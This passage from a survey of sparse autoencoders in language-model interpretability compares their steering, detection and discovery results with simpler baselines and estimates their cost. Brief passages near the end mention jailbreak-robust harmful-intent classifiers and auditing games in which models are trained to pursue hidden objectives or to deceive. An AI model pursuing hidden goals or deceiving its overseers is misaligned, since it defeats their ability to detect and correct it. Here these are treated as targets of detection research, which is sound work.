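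$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + r\,FP + FN}, \qquad r = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of posts where both the prediction and the tag mark the topic as present, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, $FN$ is the number of misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, so for a tag on 1% of posts, $r$ is about 10 and one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. This weighting favours features that rarely fire on other topics, even if they miss some relevant posts.

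They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little direct influence on the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They clamped each chosen feature on every token of Gemma 2 9B's input and reply, adding the reconstruction error back. For several forums, the average score matched the LoRA score in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher than steering, but the gap mostly closed on the judge's score for including the concept.

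As a control, they steered with 100 random features and the original Neuronpedia labels, and the scores were about as low as those in AxBench. This supports their account of the labels, because their code and judge don't seem to be inflating the results.

The title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but the experiment differs from AxBench in ways that make this hard to judge:

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
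|---|---|---|
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Concepts | 500 per site, sampled from feature labels | Tags in the 50 best-matching pairs |
| Edit for SAE features | Adding the direction | Clamping |
| Choice of strength | Per concept, from 14 values | Per pair, from 20 values |
| Prompting score | Measured | Measured again on the new tags |
| LoRA score | Measured | Taken from AxBench |

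The choice of concepts matters most. Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts and tested how well each method could produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched a dictionary of 131,000 features for those that matched some tag well, and tested only these. A developer who needs a particular concept has no guarantee that it will be among the 50. The tags also seem easier to steer towards than the old labels, because prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA, DiffMean and ReFT-r1 might also have scored higher on the new tags, but nobody ran them.

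Tuning the strength is a less likely explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen say they departed from AxBench by choosing a separate strength for each feature, but Wu and colleagues also describe choosing one for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more carefully, using 20 instructions per strength instead of ten.

Some of the settings were chosen by trial and error on layer 32 and seven of the forums. Layer 17 was not used in this tuning, so its results are the cleaner test. The method has not yet worked on another family of models. Jørgensen and Hansen tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope's SAEs and could not steer the model well.

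Their result shows that some SAE features steer far better than the AxBench average suggests, but not that they steer better than directions fitted to the same concepts. Supervised labelling also reduces a dictionary's advantage, since one could compute a difference in means for baseball directly from the tagged posts used to find a "baseball" feature.

### Why detection and control come apart

Methods that don't use dictionaries can also detect concepts well but steer poorly. The linear probe is the clearest example in the AxBench table. Its detection AUROC of 0.940 is about as high as that of any method tested, but its steering score of 0.098 is well below the 0.165 of SAE features chosen by their labels.

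Each SAE feature has an encoder vector for detection and a decoder vector for steering, so choosing a feature because it fires on the right texts tests only the encoder vector. A probe uses one vector for both, but that vector is trained to separate two sets of activations, and the direction that separates them best can differ from the direction in which the model represents the concept.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a general argument that the effect of an edit cannot be predicted from activations alone. Their simplest example has two coordinates that are always equal, $h = (x, x)$, and a model whose output depends only on the second. Across natural inputs, the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, so regressing the output on it gives a slope of 1. But changing the first coordinate alone has no effect on the output.

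The proof extends this to any direction in which the observed activations don't vary. One can add a term to the model's output function that is zero on every observed activation but not along that direction. The term leaves all the data unchanged, but it can give the effect of pushing activations along that direction any value, positive or negative. Any correlation, difference in means or probe computed from the data is therefore the same for both functions.

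This argument is strongest for small samples. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11, whose activations can vary in no more than ten dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit therefore lay outside those dimensions. With enough varied text, activations may vary in every direction, in which case the proof no longer applies. Correlated features can still mislead, as they would in the two-coordinate example if the coordinates were almost equal.

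Anyone with the model's weights can escape the problem by using gradients. For an edit $\Delta$ to the activation $h$ and an output $F$, the predicted effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\bigr]$$

which is the calculation behind attribution patching. Guo and colleagues compared it with predictions from a linear probe in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming a country's language. When they set single features to zero, the gradient predicted the correct sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases. The probe did so in 17% to 35%.

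Scores can fall below half, the expected result of guessing between two signs, because the comparison counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, where many of the features that mattered never fire, so it predicts that removing them will have no effect. This accounts for some of its errors. Probes that average over all the tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects.

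In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

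### Directions built from gradients

A direction made from gradients should steer well if gradients predict what an edit will do. Drechsel and Herbold (2026) tested this in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, using ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Their 15 tasks include grammatical number, gender, facts about cities and the language of a text. Each example pairs two continuations of the same text, such as "she" and "he".

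Their version of difference in means averages the change in activation between the two continuations. The gradient version takes the position just before the word and averages a different quantity:

$$g = \nabla_h \log p(\text{she}) - \nabla_h \log p(\text{he})$$

On a given prompt, a small step along $g$ raises the odds of "she" over "he" more than an equal step in any other direction. The activation version has no such guaranteed effect on the output. It also relies on a difference in activations that appears only once "she" or "he" is part of the input, whereas steering has to act before the model outputs either word.

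Drechsel and Herbold measured control as the average change in the target word's probability when they pushed the model towards it and away from it. They limited the strength of the push so that the model's general performance on text stayed within 1% of normal. Activation averages were the best detectors. Activation gradients gave roughly twice as much control as activation averages, but most of this advantage disappeared when the direction covered all layers instead of the best one. Averages of gradients with respect to the weights gave the most control, but using them requires editing the model's weights.

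SAE features gave the least control of any method, with an average change of 0.050, or five percentage points. This was partly due to timing, because the change rose to 0.075 when the researchers chose features by their activity before the target word. That was still far below the change from the gradient methods.

The comparison favours gradients in two ways. The score is the probability of the next word, which is what the gradients describe, and it doesn't measure the effect on a reply of several sentences. The researchers also chose the SAE features by how well each one detected the concept. If detection is a poor guide to control, another feature in the dictionary might have done better.

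### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue for choosing a feature by its effect on the output rather than by the texts that activate it. Guo and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that the two criteria rarely select the same features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) similarly says that a label based on the contexts that activate a feature most strongly may describe when the feature is active but not what it causes.

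Jørgensen and Hansen used the output score of Arad and colleagues as one of their filters, but it improved steering only modestly. Features selected by activation alone already tended to produce the topic they were tagged with. This surprised the researchers, because a feature can correlate with a topic without causing the model to produce it.

This seems to conflict with the findings of Guo and colleagues, but the two experiments had different goals. Making a reply mention baseball is a broad goal, and a feature that fires almost only on posts about baseball is a good candidate for it. Changing the probability of one correct answer depends on which parts of the model produce that answer. The strict penalty for false alarms may also have removed many features that merely accompany a topic.

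*Qwen-Scope* also chose features by activation in its two demonstrations. In one, a Qwen3 model drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The Qwen Team ranked the features by their activity on the faulty reply and suppressed one for Chinese text near the top of the ranking, after which the reply stayed in English. In the other, activating a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. Both are single cases without scores or a comparison with prompting, so they show that the method can work but don't measure how often it does.

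Computing a gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, so it is a practical way to shorten a list of candidate features. Guo and colleagues used gradients to choose up to ten features per task. In every model and task, removing these features changed the output more than removing features chosen by correlation. The average effect was also larger than with the more elaborate activation-based method from the Turkish example, but only in three of the four models.

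Gradients predict the effects of strong edits less reliably. With a push equal to a feature's highest observed activation, they predicted the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that strength, most predictions were wrong by more than half their size. Steering often needs strong pushes, so a researcher still has to try the remaining candidates and read what the model writes.

### Side effects

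Steering a model more strongly generally makes it worse at its task. For every method that Wu and colleagues tested at different strengths, replies followed the instruction less well as the strength increased. The score for including the concept kept rising with strength when they steered later layers, but rose and then fell when they steered earlier ones. ReFT-r1 gave the best trade-off, as its replies included more of the concept for any given loss in instruction following.

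Jørgensen and Hansen publish examples of steered replies. With an alcohol feature clamped, Gemma 2 9B correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking. With a China feature clamped, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in products.

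The judge can also miss a successful edit. When a feature for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave the reply a zero for concept inclusion. Such mistakes lower the scores of any method that expresses a concept indirectly.

Duan tried to predict two kinds of side effects. An edit is unstable if it changes the output in different directions on different texts, and it spreads if it alters many other features in a later layer. He measured both by adding each feature's direction with a strength of 1 at the last token of 48-token texts. He then trained a simple regression to predict the results from the dictionary's geometry, the features' activity and their direct effect on the output, and tested it on features not used in training.

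The table compares the features the regression predicted to be clean with those it predicted to be messy. Stability ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Spread is the number of other features changed per unit of effect on the output, and lower is better.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Spread, clean | Spread, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
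| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The screening improved both measures only in GPT-2 small, and the result for spread there was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. The largest practical gain was in Llama, where the features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer other features for the same effect. In Gemma, the reduction was only 4%.

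Stability was low in both larger models, even among the features predicted to be clean. Adding the same feature's direction changed the output in quite different ways from one text to the next, so a feature's label is a weak guide to what adding its direction will do on a given input.

The rules may not hold for other dictionaries either. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs with versions four times as wide, his statistics still predicted side effects, but the benefit of screening became less consistent and shifted from spread to stability. The test also used a fixed, fairly weak intervention at one token and generated no text. It is unclear whether features that appear to have few side effects under these conditions would still have few when a researcher clamps them to high values throughout a reply.

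### Steering with neurons and attention heads

No published experiment seems to have compared learned features with individual neurons or attention heads for steering a model's writing under the same conditions, although one would be easy to overlook. AxBench did not test neurons or attention heads, and neither did Jørgensen and Hansen or Drechsel and Herbold.

The closest evidence on how neurons would score on AxBench comes from the circuit experiments. Editing the distress neurons in Gemma 3 27B and the "say a capital" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B changed what each model wrote, but neither experiment tried the same edit with dictionary features. The ablation test on addition compared neurons with dictionary features, and neurons did slightly better. But destroying an ability is easier than making a model write fluently about a chosen topic, so that result doesn't help much in predicting AxBench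 scores.

Neurons would be simple to compare on AxBench. In models that don't rescale the MLP's output, raising a neuron's value by $\alpha$ adds $\alpha$ times its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to the residual stream, which is the same kind of edit as adding a decoder direction. A researcher could test these columns as steering directions, using the output score or gradients to choose among them. Neurons would probably do worst on very specific concepts, because few of them responded most strongly to particular two-word phrases.

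Attention heads don't fit this test as well. A head has no single direction to add, because its output depends on the tokens it attends to. Scaling that output strengthens or weakens whatever the head is copying at the time. This could suppress a behaviour that relies on copying, but it offers no obvious way to make a model write about baseball when the prompt doesn't mention it.

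## When a trained dictionary repays its cost

The case against feature dictionaries comes down to a short argument:

1. Each model needs its own dictionary.
2. A dictionary costs more than the alternatives.
3. The alternatives do the job as well.
4. Researchers should therefore use the alternatives.

Prompting and ReFT-r1 scored far higher than dictionary features at steering a model towards a concept chosen in advance, so the case for training a dictionary is weak there. It is stronger when researchers don't yet know which concept matters, because they can't fit a direction for a concept before naming it.

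### One dictionary for each model

Each model needs its own dictionary, though close relatives such as chat versions can share one. Each model also needs its own fitted directions, so needing a separate dictionary is a disadvantage only because dictionaries take more resources to replace.

A single dictionary may be enough when the task is to study a set of texts rather than a model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, were preparing data for a classifier of harmful requests, with harmful examples from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. One of the dictionary features that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers point out that a dictionary for Gemma 2 could expose such faults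 even if the classifier will later run on a larger model that has no dictionary, because the faults are in the data.

### The break-even sum

Let $F$ be the cost of training and labelling a dictionary, $d$ the cost of choosing a feature for one concept, and $c$ the cost of fitting a direction for one concept. For $N$ concepts, the dictionary costs $F + Nd$ and the directions cost $Nc$. If $c$ is larger than $d$, the dictionary is cheaper when

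$$N > \frac{F}{c - d}$$

The generated examples in AxBench cost less than \$0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for one concept cost at most 0.86 cents. Running an 8-billion-parameter model on them adds a small fraction of a cent. The table uses assumptions that favor dictionaries, namely that the labels are accurate and choosing a feature costs nothing ($d = 0$). The fixed costs come from the earlier estimates, at the same \$2.50 per H100-hour.

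| Dictionary | Fixed cost | Break-even at 0.86 cents per concept | Break-even at \$1 per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of Qwen3-8B, labelled | \$56 | 6,500 concepts | 56 concepts |
| All 36 layers, labelled by a cheap model | \$240 | 28,000 concepts | 240 concepts |
| All 36 layers, labelled by a model ten times dearer | \$1,590 | 184,000 concepts | 1,590 concepts |
| Gemma Scope, training only | \$83,000 | 9.6 million concepts | 83,000 concepts |

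The last column includes the cost of a person's time. At \$60 an hour, one minute spent defining a concept and checking its examples costs \$1, over 100 times as much as the examples. Adding this cost lowers the break-even point for a single layer from thousands of concepts to a few dozen. But someone who checks the examples for a direction should presumably also check what a feature does, which also raises $d$.

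Training a dictionary is easier to justify when more people use it, because they share the fixed cost. If 1,000 people used Gemma Scope, each would need about 9,600 concepts at the lower price to repay that cost. However, people can also share fitted directions, since each is just a list of a few thousand numbers. Ten users who all want a direction for baseball need only one, so the comparison depends on the number of different concepts. $F$ is close to zero for anyone who can download a suitable dictionary, so this calculation matters only to whoever is deciding whether to train one.

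A dictionary is harder to justify when choosing a feature also takes labelled data. In AxBench, picking the feature that best detected a concept used the same labelled examples as fitting a direction. In that case $d = c$, and the dictionary never breaks even, however many concepts are studied. If choosing a feature took half as many examples as fitting a direction, the break-even point would be twice as high as when choosing takes none.

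Jørgensen and Hansen chose features using tagged posts and tuned the strength for each one. They report that the whole experiment takes less than 24 hours on an H100 node for most forums. If the node has a single chip, that costs up to \$60 for 50 concepts, or \$1.20 each. Much of this probably pays for tuning the strength, which a fitted direction would also need.

For a small project, the quality of the result matters more than the difference in compute cost. A researcher studying 20 concepts in one layer saves less than \$56 by fitting directions.

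### Detecting a concept that someone has named

Dictionaries looked promising for detection because a classifier built from a few meaningful features might learn from less data and rely less on coincidental patterns in the training set. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained classifiers mainly on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. Five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, used the activations directly. The SAE classifier applied logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

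The study tested whether adding SAEs to the ordinary methods improves results. For each task, it selected the method with the best score on validation data, once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on separate test data. With plenty of balanced examples, an SAE classifier had the best validation score in 14 tasks, but including SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. SAEs also brought no average gain when training data was scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

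Features also worked poorly on unfamiliar text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the ordinary classifier in that comparison was too weak. When they let the SAE classifier use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, it beat the last-token methods on 19.6% of tasks instead of 2.2%. When they also let the ordinary methods use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that improvements from SAEs repeatedly disappeared during the project once the researchers had worked hard enough on a baseline.

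Smith and colleagues found much the same on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tested their classifiers on datasets not used in training and on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on this new data, with an AUROC of more than 0.999. Classifiers based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. Classifiers based on about 20 features fit it well but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

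Part of the problem is that the dictionary discards relevant information. A linear probe trained on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data. "Harmful intent" may also not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many of them. The test slightly favoured the linear probe, because the researchers had already used SAEs to clean the data. Without that cleaning, the probe might have learned to rely on question marks.

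### Finding a concept that nobody has named

All these tests start with a chosen concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most of the disagreement about SAEs comes from whether a task starts with a concept or has to find one. SAEs have had negative results on tasks that take a concept as input, such as detection and steering, and positive results on tasks that produce one as output. They call the output concepts "unknown", meaning only that the researcher cannot say in advance which concept will answer the question. For example, a researcher who is familiar with surprise may not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

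Their main example is a 2025 study led by Movva. The researchers took collections of texts, such as news headlines, and trained an SAE on their embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text. They selected the features that best predicted an outcome, such as reader engagement, and had a language model describe each one. They used these descriptions as hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model, topic models or counts of short phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Selecting coordinates of the embeddings directly, without an SAE, also did worse.

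This is good evidence that trained dictionaries are useful for discovery, because the comparison included methods that need less compute. It is less relevant to interventions, because the study used the dictionary to describe texts, not to change a model's behaviour.

In the other main example, which does involve interventions, Anthropic researchers studied a model that had written a line of verse ending in "grab it". Before it began the next line, features for words rhyming with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active, and the line ended with "rabbit". Interventions also supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme. Peng and colleagues note that a vaguer feature, active on all animals, would have made it hard to tell planning from improvisation.

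They also argue that discovery can tolerate unreliable features, unlike detection, where every feature error lowers the score. Once researchers have used a feature to find a possible concept, they can label the texts for that concept directly and test whether the prediction holds, without using the feature again.

This check can expose a false lead, but it can't reveal concepts that the dictionary missed, and a dictionary may miss many. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on synthetic data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real models may behave differently, but failing to find a concept in the dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

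### Repairing code-switching and repetition

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team used dictionary features to reduce two rare faults through further training. The first was code-switching, where a model slips into the wrong language partway through an answer. For each language, the team ranked features by their average value on text in that language minus their average on other languages. The top-ranked Chinese feature grew stronger over the tokens before a switch to Chinese. Subtracting its direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the direction for an irrelevant language had almost no effect.

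The team then added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{s} \max\bigl(0,\; f_s(x) - \alpha_s\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $f_s(x)$ is the value of a Chinese feature before the encoder sets any values to zero, and $\alpha_s$ is that feature's average value for the language of the text. The penalty applies only to non-Chinese text, so the model can still write Chinese when it should. In one setting, the share of answers that wrongly switched to Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 0.53% for the best competing training method. In Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 0.96% to 0.66%, barely better than the competitors' 0.70%. The larger model's scores on seven general benchmarks changed by between −2.9 and +2.4 points.

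These results are useful, but the task did not require discovery because the team already knew that the unwanted language was Chinese. They ranked features by a difference in means, which one could instead compute on the activations themselves, then penalise movement in the resulting direction. The experiment did not compare against this method, so it shows that the features work but not that the task needed a dictionary.

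The second fault was endless repetition. The team looked for features that were much stronger on the last occurrence of a token in a loop than on its first. Amplifying these features made normal answers repetitive, and suppressing them reduced the repetition. Unexpectedly, the same features were also active when a model repeated a question on request or copied out the choices in a multiple-choice test, so penalising them as before could have damaged this useful behaviour.

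So the team used the features to produce bad examples. During reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, they amplified the features in one answer in each group. This gave the model a looping answer to learn from, which it would rarely have produced on its own. In all three Qwen3 models tested, repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Steering had not worked for producing good examples, because it cannot supply correct multi-step reasoning and may make the text less fluent, but fluency doesn't matter in an answer that the model is learning to avoid.

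The overlap with ordinary repetition was unexpected, and it changed the repair. But researchers could also have used the token pairs that revealed the features to fit a direction, and measuring activations along that direction on normal text might have revealed the same overlap.

### Searching for hidden objectives

A safety audit is a harder test of discovery, because the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective and ask other teams to identify it. Smith and colleagues count auditing among the few signs of promise for SAEs. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether SAEs could help verify that a model is not planning deceptively or pursuing hidden goals. Anthropic used dictionary features in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this does not show what the company would have missed without them.

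A team that succeeds with a dictionary might also have succeeded without it, by questioning the model or reading its training data. The most informative game would therefore give several teams the same model, data and time, but give only some of them a dictionary. Giving other teams a searchable list of neuron descriptions would show whether the dictionary itself helped or whether any list of labelled units would have worked as well.

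### Cheaper tools for discovery

Ordinary classifiers can sometimes do this exploratory work. In a collection of human and ChatGPT writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a dictionary feature for punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts happened to end more often in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. They then showed that this could be found without a dictionary. When they ran their logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

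A second case was more favourable to SAEs. On CoLA, a well-known test of grammaticality, a feature for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the official labels and often seemed to be right. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also helped reveal the errors, but the single feature was much more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because the regression was trained on the faulty labels.

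In both cases, the researchers found the fault with a dictionary first and only afterwards with the method that takes less compute. They already knew what to look for by then, so the second method looks better than it might in a blind test. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, though they think they could plausibly have found them another way with more time. A probe also gives a single direction that mixes everything separating the two classes, while a dictionary gives several features that researchers can inspect one by one.

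Neurons with written descriptions are the closest substitute for a dictionary, because they provide a searchable list without training. At the price and excerpt length assumed for Qwen3-8B's features, reading the excerpts for all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would cost about \$290, or twice that with separate descriptions for positive and negative values. Peng and colleagues maintain that descriptions fit SAE features much better than they fit neurons. Later tests on Gemma 3 4B supported this for weaker activations but showed little difference for the strongest ones.

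Browsing descriptions would still have missed some important neurons, such as those that track the last digit of a sum. Neurons also did worst on very specific concepts, and the discovery about rhyme depended on a feature as specific as "rabbit". Most of the successful neuron studies began with a target chosen in advance. They show that neurons can represent a concept, but not that someone browsing a list would have found it.

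Movva's comparison is also inconclusive, because embedding coordinates are not MLP neurons. The Jacobian lens is another candidate, because it can be used without first naming a concept. Smith and colleagues would like research on cheaper SAEs of acceptable quality or other ways of grouping activations into features. A rough dictionary might be enough for exploration.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course and still released Gemma Scope 2

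In the same 2025 report, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give less priority to fundamental research on SAEs. Their results on harmful intent alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had also reported negative results on classification, steering and removing knowledge from models. The positive results with clear comparisons mostly concerned narrow or contrived tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. It turned to comparing models, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length.

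They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating unexplained failures, but warned that it is extremely hard to tell which current faults are fundamental and which are fixable. They recommended that SAE researchers spend less effort on reconstructing activations with fewer features and more on understanding why dictionaries fall short in practical tasks.

Later that year, the team released Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms the lower priority and says the team released the dictionaries because it still hoped other researchers would find them useful. The quality of outside researchers' work with the first collection had encouraged McDougall and colleagues. They were more interested in seeing the new one used to trace large circuits and debug strange behaviour than in new SAE designs. They also invited researchers to compare SAE steering with fitted directions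 and to look for tasks where SAEs could compete with simple baselines.
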